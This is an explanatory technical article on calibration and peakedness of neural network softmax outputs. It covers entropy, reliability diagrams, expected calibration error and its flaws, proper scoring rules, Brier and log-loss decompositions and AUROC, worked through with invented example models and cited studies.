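# Peaked softmax outputs, calibration and reliability in neural networks

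## Softmax outputs, confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. It usually gives every class a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. A language model does the same each time it produces a token (a word or a piece of one), with every token it can produce as a class. An output is peaked when nearly all of the probability falls on one option instead of spreading over several. The prediction is often right when the output is peaked, but it can still be wrong. The terms for distinguishing how peaked an output is from whether the prediction is right come partly from machine learning and partly from weather forecasting, where people have been checking published probabilities against the weather for a century.

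### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A network that classifies photographs as cats, dogs or foxes might produce the logits 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat", and the largest probability, 0.67, is the confidence of the prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which started most of the recent work on calibration, uses the term this way.

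Now multiply all three logits by the same number (probabilities rounded):

| Logits | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.5, 0 (halved) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 (doubled) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e to the power of the difference between their logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive number c raises every ratio to the power c. If "cat" is 2.7 times as probable as "dog", doubling the logits makes it 7.4 times as probable. Ratios above one stay above one, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, therefore stays the same, while confidence can move anywhere between an even split and certainty. Two networks can make the same predictions, and the same mistakes, with very different levels of confidence.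 Engineers use this property to correct a trained network's confidence by dividing its logits by one number, the temperature. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) notes that a temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it.

The last column of the table shows entropy, which is minus the sum of p log p over the classes, using natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability (1.10 for three classes). Peakedness is how concentrated a model's outputs are across a set of inputs, usually measured by mean confidence and mean entropy.

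Confidence and entropy can disagree about which output is more peaked. The output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has higher confidence than (0.5, 0.5, 0), but it also has higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69) because the second output rules out one class. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) sets out conditions for a measure of concentration. Such a measure should be lowest for the uniform distribution and highest when one outcome is certain, change continuously, ignore the order of the labels, and rise whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Entropy meets the condition about labels, but variance, a common choice for numerical forecasts, does not. Variance depends on where the outcomes lie on a scale, and classes such as cat, dog and fox have no scale.

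### Calibration and overconfidence

Anyone can compute peakedness without knowing a single correct answer. Calibration needs the answers. In the example of Guo and colleagues, if a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Written as a condition for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

The calibration condition applies to groups of predictions. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single prediction made at 0.7 is either right or wrong, so it misses by either 0.3 or 0.7. It takes many such predictions to show whether 0.7 was a good estimate. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce an early check of this kind, published by Hallenbeck in 1920, which sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by stated probability.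 It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly low.

A model is overconfident at a given confidence level if its accuracy on predictions made at that level is lower than its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. In a well-known example of overconfidence, Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This result doesn't show that large networks are overconfident in general. Lane cites later work in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

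The calibration described so far concerns only the winning class and is called top-class calibration, or confidence calibration in much of the literature. Full calibration is stricter, requiring that among all inputs given the same probabilities for every class, the classes occur in those proportions. For example, if a classifier of iris flowers outputs 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, then 70% of the flowers that get this output should be setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica.

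The difference can matter in practice. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers in a self-driving car that both give 0.9 to "no creature" for the same image. One gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". A top-class test treats these outputs as the same, though the car might well need to act differently on them. The paper also constructs a three-class model that passes the top-class test but fails the stronger test of all the class probabilities. The model outputs the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often, so its confidence is always 0.6, and its top class is right 60% of the time. But when the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), so the first class never occurs despite its stated probability of 0.1.

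The two conditions are not always equivalent when there are only two classes, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues say they are. Suppose a model predicts two classes equally often and always gives the predicted class 0.8. It is right 90% of the time when it predicts the first class and 70% when it predicts the second. It passes the top-class test because it is right 80% of the time overall, but neither of its two outputs matches the observed frequencies. A stricter condition that also accounts for the predicted class rules this model out. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) calls that condition "top-label calibration", while Lane uses the same phrase for the weaker test. Most experiments on neural networks use the weaker test, and "calibrated" without qualification usually refers to it.

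### The meanings of "sharpness"

Forecasters call peakedness sharpness. The word is a nuisance, because two other quantities also go by it.

Forecasters use "sharpness" as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) do in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, to mean the concentration of the predictive distributions, which depends only on the forecasts. An older and wider usage also depends on the outcomes. According to Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, the meteorologist Sanders in 1963 split the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and what happened, into a calibration part and a part he called sharpness, which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the forecast. Ten years later Murphy split this second part into the uncertainty of the outcome itself and a term now known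 as resolution, which measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of inputs that receive different predictions.

Some machine-learning papers still use "sharpness" to mean resolution. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define it as the variance of E[Y | f(X)], where f(X) is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. *Parity Calibration* (2023) sorts predictions into bins and computes "sharpness" from the observed frequency in each bin. Both measures require outcomes, and a model's outputs can become arbitrarily peaked without raising either. Pohle shows that more peaked forecasts have higher resolution if they are calibrated, so the two uses of "sharpness", for peakedness and for resolution, agree in that case. They do not agree for miscalibrated forecasts, which are the ones people worry about.

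Researchers who study training also use "sharpness" to describe the shape of the training loss as a function of the network's weights. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move a little, and flat if it rises slowly. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) lists several definitions, one of which uses the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. "Curvature" is a better name for this property, because it describes the loss around the learned weights, whereas peakedness describes the outputs those weights produce.

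Interest in curvature comes from the long-standing idea that flat minima generalise better to new data, which motivated the training method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which models at sharp and flat minima both generalise perfectly, so the link is looser than that idea suggests. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that training for low curvature implicitly raises the entropy of the outputs, and they find lower calibration error in their experiments. A method that reduces curvature may therefore also make the outputs less peaked, which is a good reason not to call both properties "sharpness".

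### As sharp as calibration allows

Gneiting and colleagues say that a forecaster should aim at "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". In other words, the best forecast is the most concentrated of those that are calibrated.

One simulation ran for 10,000 rounds. Each round drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast the outcome's exact distribution. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run record, so it always forecast a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. A standard calibration check did not distinguish between them. The ideal forecaster's 90% prediction intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%. But the ideal forecaster's intervals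 had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster, so its forecasts were much more informative.

Gneiting and colleagues worked with continuous quantities such as wind speed, and they offered the principle as a deliberately loose conjecture. Pohle reports that Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for forecasts that are calibrated in the full sense. That condition is hard to meet, and the principle gives no guidance when it fails. For example, if a forecaster sees μ only through noise and takes the reading at face value, the mean squared error is 1 plus the noise variance, compared with 2 for a forecaster who ignores the reading. Using the reading therefore reduces the error only when the noise variance is below 1. The principle does not cover this trade-off because the forecaster who uses the noisy reading is not calibrated. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities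 as Model Predictions* (2026) describes the same tension in general terms, with calibration becoming harder to maintain as predictions become more informative.

### Three models with the same accuracy

The same trade-offs appear in a classifier small enough to check by hand. Three invented models, A, B and C, each face 1,000 inputs with two possible classes. Half the inputs are easy, and every model gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and every model gets 55% right. That makes 475 plus 275 correct predictions, an accuracy of 75% for all three. (Let the errors fall evenly over the two predicted classes, so that the proviso about two-class problems does not come into play.) The models differ only in their confidence:

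| Model | Confidence on easy inputs | Confidence on hard inputs | Mean confidence | Mean entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.19 |

A is calibrated, since it assigns a probability of 0.75 to each of 1,000 predictions and 750 are right. B is also calibrated, at both of its values. C is overconfident at both of its values, slightly on the easy inputs and badly on the hard ones, where it assigns 0.90 but is right 55% of the time. Its probabilities imply 55 errors in the whole set, but it makes 250.

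A and B have the same mean confidence because they are equally accurate, and a calibrated model's mean confidence always equals its accuracy. B is more peaked, which shows only in its lower entropy. Two such different models can both be calibrated because they base their outputs on different features of the input. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated if it takes any feature, however crude, and outputs the class frequencies for each value of that feature. A uses only which class it predicts, while B also uses whether the input is easy.

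The extra information is useful when a decision depends on it. Suppose that acting on a prediction gains 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, so that acting makes sense only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. A user of model A never acts and gains nothing. A user of model B acts on the 500 easy inputs and gains 475 − 100 = 375. A user of model C, the most peaked of the three, acts on every input and ends with a loss, at 750 − 1,000 = −250.

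C's outputs still separate easy inputs from hard ones as well as B's do. B and C have the same resolution in Sun and colleagues' sense, 0.04, if the event is "the prediction is right", while A's is zero. Someone who knew the observed frequencies could turn C into B by replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.90 with 0.55.

No level of peakedness between A's and C's marks a model as reliable. Swapping B's two confidence values, so that the easy inputs get 0.55 and the hard ones 0.95, leaves the mean confidence, mean entropy, accuracy and histogram of outputs unchanged, but now only 275 of the 500 predictions at 0.95 are right. Pohle gives a continuous example in which a forecaster knows μ but reverses its sign. The forecasts are exactly as concentrated as the ideal ones, but their mean squared error is 5 instead of 1.

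## How to measure peakedness and calibration together

Models A, B and C are hypothetical, so their accuracy at each confidence level is given, but for a real network we have to estimate it from examples with known answers. The usual tools are a confidence histogram, a reliability diagram and the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE has well-known faults, and a method that discards all the useful information in the confidences can bring it close to zero. It should therefore be reported with a measure of overall quality, such as log loss.

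### From held-out predictions to a single number

The test examples must be ones the network did not train on, because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do much worse on new ones. Adjusting the confidences after training requires a third set of examples. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, warn that fitting the adjustment on the training data can make calibration look better than it is.

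For each held-out example, the evaluator records the predicted probability of every class and the true class. A histogram of the confidences, together with mean confidence and mean entropy, describes how peaked the outputs are.

The simplest check against the true classes is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is 0 for A and B and 0.195 for C, which is overconfident on average. A large difference proves that a model is miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated model can also have a difference of zero. If model B's two confidence values were swapped, the difference would still be 0, even though confidence would be 0.40 too high at one level and 0.40 too low at the other.

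A reliability diagram shows calibration separately at each confidence level. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, usually 10 to 20, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. B has two points, both on the diagonal. C has one point slightly below it (confidence 0.99, accuracy 0.95) and one far below it (confidence 0.90, accuracy 0.55).

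ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. For C this gives ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.195. A and B both get 0, and B with its values swapped gets 0.40. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that difference when all the calibration errors have the same sign. C's errors do, so its ECE is 0.195 for any choice of bins, but for most real models ECE depends on that choice.

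### Where ECE goes wrong

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plot rain forecasts for 92 days at Niamey, Niger. The diagrams differ drastically with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Each bin holds only about ten forecasts on average, and small bins are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.8, the share that turn out right will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, just by chance. With 1,000 predictions, the average difference is about 0.01. ECE adds up absolute differences, so chance differences in separate bins don't cancel out, and a calibrated model looks miscalibrated. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes binned ECE as biased, inconsistent (it need not approach the true value as data accumulate) and prone to overestimate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that,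 for a version that squares the differences, the bias from sampling becomes negligible when there are far fewer bins than examples.

However, using fewer bins makes each one wider, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with 1,000 predictions, in which the 450 made at 0.52 confidence are all wrong and the 550 made at 0.58 are all right. Ten equal-width bins put both groups in the same bin, where mean confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. Fifteen equal-width bins happen to separate the groups, which raises ECE to 0.465.

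Equal-width bins also suit trained networks poorly, because most confidences lie near 1 and one or two bins usually hold most of the predictions. Nixon and colleagues propose bins that each hold the same number of predictions. They ranked several recalibration methods on one CIFAR-10 network, using between 10 and 50 bins, and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 with equally filled bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so the rankings still varied considerably with the number of bins even when the bins were equally filled.

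Regardless of binning, ECE measures calibration only for the winning class, although a physician may care a great deal about the second or third most probable disease. It also pools all the classes, so overconfidence about one can offset underconfidence about another. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a correction that replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class before averaging, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181, which suggests that the correction had improved little beyond what ECE measures.

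Choices like these can change which method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 under 32 variants of the calibration error, and six of the eight came first under at least one variant. Ordinary temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, came first only under standard ECE and the three variants most similar to it. A difference in ECE between two methods is weak evidence unless it holds with different bins.

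Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice by deriving the bins from the data. Their procedure sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each distinct value as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower event frequency than the group before it, the procedure merges the two. It stops when the frequencies never fall from one group to the next, and the remaining groups are the bins. The result is reproducible, and it approaches the true curve as data accumulate if the true event frequency never falls as the forecast rises. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails for B with its values swapped, where the procedure would merge everything into one bin and draw a flat line at 0.75. Dimitriadis and colleagues also add bands that show how far a calibrated forecast would stray from the diagonal by chance, which are useful on any kind of reliability diagram.

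### Proper scoring rules

Even with better bins, A and B would both have an ECE of zero, although B is much more useful. Distinguishing them requires a score that measures the overall quality of the probabilities, not just their calibration. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher one. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports that this definition already appears in a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

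The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose that an event has probability q and a forecaster states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is out of the forecaster's hands, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above one half, this falls as p rises, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 does best by stating 1. The rule therefore rewards peaked outputs even when they are unjustified. Accuracy has the milder defect of being proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether p is on the correct side of one half.

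Log loss is also strictly proper, and differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme confidence. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) gives an example with two equally common inputs, for which the event has probability 0.1 and 0.9. A predictor outputs ε for the first and 1 − ε for the second. As ε shrinks to zero, a smoothed version of the calibration error approaches 0.05, but the log loss grows without limit. At ε = 0.000001, the log loss is 1.38, compared with 0.33 for the true probabilities, while the Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.09. Log loss is therefore better at detecting outputs that are much too peaked, while the Brier score is less likely to be dominated by a few extreme mistakes.

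### Splitting the Brier score

A low Brier score can come from good calibration, from informative predictions or from an easy problem, and a decomposition that goes back to Murphy separates these. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let S be the stated probability, and let C be the observed frequency among all the cases that receive the same S. Write the error Y − S as (Y − C) + (C − S) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because within a group of cases with the same S, C − S is constant and Y − C averages to zero. This leaves

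E[(Y − S)²] = E[(Y − C)²] + E[(C − S)²]

By the same argument, the variance of Y is E[(Y − C)²] plus the variance of C. Substituting gives

Brier score = Var(Y) − Var(C) + E[(C − S)²]

or, in words, outcome variance minus resolution plus calibration error. The calibration error here squares the differences where ECE takes absolute values.

For models A, B and C, the event is that the prediction is right. This happens 75% of the time, so the outcome variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. Model A has no resolution and no calibration error, so it scores 0.188. Model B has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.148. Model C has the same resolution as B but a calibration error of ½ × 0.04² + ½ × 0.35² = 0.062, so it scores 0.210. C's confidences contain information that A's lack, but C scores worse than A because its overconfidence adds more to the score than its resolution subtracts.

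The same thing happened to real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues decompose the scores for the rain forecasts at Niamey, using their automatic bins (they call resolution "discrimination"):

| Forecast | Brier score | Outcome variance | Resolution | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European ensemble, raw | 0.266 | 0.244 | 0.044 | 0.066 |
| European ensemble, corrected | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
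| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.056 | 0.017 |

The raw ensemble comes from one of the world's leading forecasting systems, but its score of 0.266 is worse than the 0.244 that a forecaster would get by stating the season's overall rain frequency every day (the climatological forecast). The ensemble had higher resolution than the climatological forecast, but its poor calibration outweighed that advantage. Statistical correction removed most of the calibration error, with some loss of resolution. With only 92 days of data, small differences between rows may be due to chance.

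The classical formula is exact when a model outputs a limited number of distinct values. If an evaluator groups continuous outputs into bins, the three terms don't add up exactly to the score. Dimitriadis and colleagues get an exact sum by defining each term as a difference between mean scores. Their calibration error is the mean score of the original forecasts minus the mean score after recalibration.

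Berta and colleagues use that idea to estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a flexible correction to a model's outputs on part of the data, then measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. An imperfect correction achieves only part of the possible reduction, so on average the estimate is a lower bound, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. On tasks with a known calibration error, their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for two classes, and the most accurate of five for more than two classes.

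### When log loss equals entropy

Log loss has a similar decomposition, and it gives the most direct link between peakedness and quality. Take all the inputs for which a fully calibrated model outputs the same list of probabilities, s₁ to s_K. Calibration means that class k is the true one in a share s_k of these cases. When it is, the log loss is −log s_k. The average loss over the group is therefore

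−Σ s_k log s_k

which is the entropy of the output. Averaging over all the groups shows that a fully calibrated model's expected log loss equals its mean output entropy. Among fully calibrated models on the same task, the one with the lower mean entropy always has the lower log loss, so here the more peaked model really is the better one.

To guarantee that a model's average entropy equals its expected log loss, the model must be fully calibrated, for every class. Suppose that a three-class model always gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to its first, second and third choices. The first choice is right 60% of the time, the second is never right, and the third is right 40% of the time. The model is calibrated for its top class, but its entropy is 0.90 and its log loss is 1.23.

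Without calibration the link breaks. The general formula, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive for any proper loss, has two parts in the case of log loss. One is the mean entropy of the observed frequencies, not of the model's own outputs. The other is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence from the outputs to those frequencies, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. A model can lower its own entropy at will by multiplying its logits, but that does nothing to the observed frequencies. The invented models show the result:

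| Model | Mean entropy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 0 |
| B | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.148 | 0 |
| C | 0.191 | 0.667 | 0.210 | 0.195 |
| B, values swapped | 0.443 | 0.992 | 0.308 | 0.400 |

Entropy and log loss both fall from A to B. C has by far the lowest entropy but a higher log loss than A or B. An ideal correction would turn C into B and reduce the log loss by 0.667 − 0.443 = 0.224, which is C's calibration error measured in log loss.

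The difference between log loss and mean entropy is itself a useful check. For predictions made with confidence p in a two-class problem, of which a share q are right, it works out as

(p − q) × ln(p / (1 − p))

This difference is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident, and the same error counts for more at higher confidence. For C, it is 0.18 on the easy inputs and 0.77 on the hard ones, an average of 0.48. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in mean confidence minus accuracy, so a difference of zero does not prove calibration. Researchers still use this comparison of averages for language models, which have far too many possible outputs to bin. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) derive it from ordinary calibration by replacing "right or wrong" with log loss and dropping the requirement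 that the match hold at each level of entropy separately.

The inputs also limit how peaked a calibrated model can usefully become. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the loss of a calibrated model further, into information that the model discards and uncertainty that remains even with full knowledge of the input. In their example, an event has probability 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and a model outputs 0.5 for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from discarded information, which a better model could recover. No model that sees only these inputs could remove the other 0.09. Adjusting the outputs afterwards can't recover any of the 0.16, because they are all the same.

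### Replacing every confidence with the accuracy

A constant output is harmless in a textbook, where readers can recognize it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024; ICLR 2025) shows that it would look like an excellent result by the standards of many published experiments.

They took the most downloaded vision transformer in a popular library of image models. (A vision transformer is a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches.) They set aside 10,000 labelled ImageNet photographs for recalibration and tested on another 40,000. Their method, mean replacement, leaves every predicted class alone and replaces every confidence with one number, the network's accuracy on the first 10,000 photographs. The remaining probability goes in equal shares to the other 999 classes. They compared this with temperature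 scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a never-falling curve from stated to observed probabilities. All the figures are multiplied by 100, and ECE uses 15 bins:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
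| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement gives every photograph the same confidence, so nobody can use confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand. Yet on accuracy and ECE alone, it easily beats every other method, because it cuts ECE from 9.42 to 0.18 percent without changing any predictions. The problem shows up in log loss, which more than doubles from 65 to 145, and in the Brier score, which rises from 22.7 to 27.5. It would also show up in AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

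The jump in log loss comes from both the constant confidence and the equal split of the remaining probability among the other 999 classes, which erases the information in the network's output about its second and third choices. When a prediction is wrong, the true class gets a probability of about 0.00015, which gives a loss of about 8.8. By a simple calculation from the published accuracy, the equal split accounts for about 103 of the 145 points. A version of the trick that kept the proportions among the other classes would therefore have a lower log loss and be harder to catch.

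Chidambaram and Ge repeated the experiment with three other ImageNet networks and with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mean replacement had the lowest ECE every time, never above 0.34 percent, but it always raised log loss. Log loss rose least on CIFAR-10, from 29 to 39. When a prediction on that dataset is wrong, the remaining probability is divided among only nine other classes, one of which is correct.

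The losses in the table are infinite where histogram binning or isotonic regression gave a class a probability of exactly zero, because a single photograph of that class then makes the average infinite. The Brier score still distinguishes the two methods, and isotonic regression scores better.

Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that report mainly or only accuracy and calibration error, and note that Guo and colleagues put the log loss results in an appendix. They object that a reader who sees only accuracy and ECE cannot tell a real improvement from a loss of information. They do not dispute the papers' findings, and later work has confirmed much of what the papers reported.

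### Reading a calibration-sharpness diagram

Chidambaram and Ge propose a diagram that shows both. It rests on a decomposition that covers the Brier score and log loss at once. Take a smooth, strictly convex function φ of a list of probabilities. The Bregman divergence d(x, y) is the height of φ at x above the tangent to φ at y:

d(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y) · (x − y)

If φ is the sum of squares, this is the squared distance between x and y, which leads to the Brier score. If φ is Σ x log x, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which leads to log loss. Now let Z be the label, written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Let X be the model's output, and let C be the class frequencies among inputs that receive that output. Then

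E[d(Z, X)] = (E[φ(Z)] − E[φ(C)]) + E[d(C, X)]

This follows because, for a given output, d(Z, X) is φ(Z) plus terms linear in Z. C is the average of Z over the inputs with that output, so replacing Z with C leaves the average of the linear terms unchanged. The only remaining difference is between the average of φ(Z) and φ(C).

The last term, E[d(C, X)], is the calibration error. Chidambaram and Ge call the part in brackets the sharpness gap, where "sharpness" relates to resolution, not peakedness. For the Brier score of a single event, the gap is the outcome variance minus the resolution. It is 0.188 for A and 0.148 for both B and C, although C is much more peaked than B. A constant output has the largest possible gap, so it is the worst of the fully calibrated predictors.

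The decomposition pairs each loss with its own calibration error, so Chidambaram and Ge advise choosing the loss first and reporting the calibration error that belongs to it. The Brier score goes with squared differences. The absolute differences in ordinary ECE do not belong to any Bregman divergence. (Berta and colleagues get round this with a loss that changes with the prediction.)

With 1,000 classes, nobody can estimate C for every possible output. Chidambaram and Ge therefore prove that, for both the Brier score and log loss, the top-class calibration error is never larger than the full one. A large top-class error therefore means the full error is also large, but a small one may leave problems elsewhere in the output. They warn against computing the loss itself from the top class alone. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes, with slightly more on a class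 that is always wrong, has a top-class Brier score near zero but a score of about 1 over all the classes.

The diagram has confidence along the horizontal axis and contains three things:

- A curve shows accuracy at each confidence level. Instead of bins, it uses a weighted average over predictions with similar confidence. As in a reliability diagram, a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence.
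- A band around the curve shows the loss at that confidence level that remains after subtracting the top-class calibration error. Its width also depends on how many predictions are there, so a wide band marks a place where the model loses a lot for reasons other than its stated confidence.
- A density plot shows where the confidences lie. A bad stretch of the curve matters little if the model hardly ever outputs those values.

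Mean replacement is easy to spot in such a diagram because it has a single confidence value, on the diagonal, inside a very wide band. The difference between histogram binning and isotonic regression is harder to see. The density plot shows that histogram binning makes almost no predictions at confidences around 0.2, where an ordinary reliability diagram makes it look poorly calibrated. The bands show that its real weakness is lost information.

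The diagrams also show that temperature scaling raised the vision transformer's confidences. Both its calibration and its log loss improved, so the original network must have been underconfident on the whole and needed more peaked outputs. Neural networks are usually described as overconfident.

The diagram's band includes any miscalibration among the classes below the top one, as well as uncertainty that no model could remove, so bands can be compared fairly only between models tested on the same data. As with binning, the results can also depend on a chosen width, in this case the range of confidence that the smoothing averages over (the bandwidth). Chidambaram and Ge got consistent results with bandwidths of 0.01 to 0.05, but wider ones could change which method looked best calibrated.

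### What to report

An evaluation that covers peakedness and calibration together needs only a few items, all from the same held-out examples:

- accuracy, with the number of examples;
- mean confidence and mean entropy, with a histogram of the confidences;
- log loss and the Brier score, computed over all classes and set beside the mean entropy, since a log loss well above it points to overconfidence;
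- ECE for more than one number of bins, stating whether the bins are equally wide or equally full;
- a reliability diagram with chance bands, or a calibration-sharpness diagram.

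## How to test whether peaked outputs are more often right

A network's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be lower when its predictions are wrong. Model C is overconfident, but its confidence is higher on easy inputs than on hard ones. Researchers use the term discrimination for how well confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. Someone who only wants to know which predictions to check by hand needs this ranking more than the exact confidence values.

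### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong prediction by the same model, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. At 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and below 0.5 the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

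Model B makes 750 correct predictions (475 easy, 275 hard) and 250 wrong ones (25 easy, 225 hard), so there are 187,500 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 475 × 225 = 106,875 of them, where it concerns an easy input and the wrong one a hard input. Another 475 × 25 + 275 × 225 = 73,750 pairs are ties. This gives

AUROC = (106,875 + ½ × 73,750) / 187,500 = 0.77

C ranks the inputs in the same order as B, so its AUROC is also 0.77, even though its ECE is 0.195. A is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50. Swapping B's values gives an AUROC of 0.23.

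Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give a more extreme example with two invented stock predictors. The first is right 95% of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.95, so it has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it assigns 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40 and its AUROC is 1, so an investor who ignores every prediction made at 0.4 avoids every mistake. Over 1,000 predictions, that investor makes 400 gains and no losses, while the first predictor yields 950 gains and 50 losses. The second predictor is therefore better only if a loss is more than 11 times as large as a gain.

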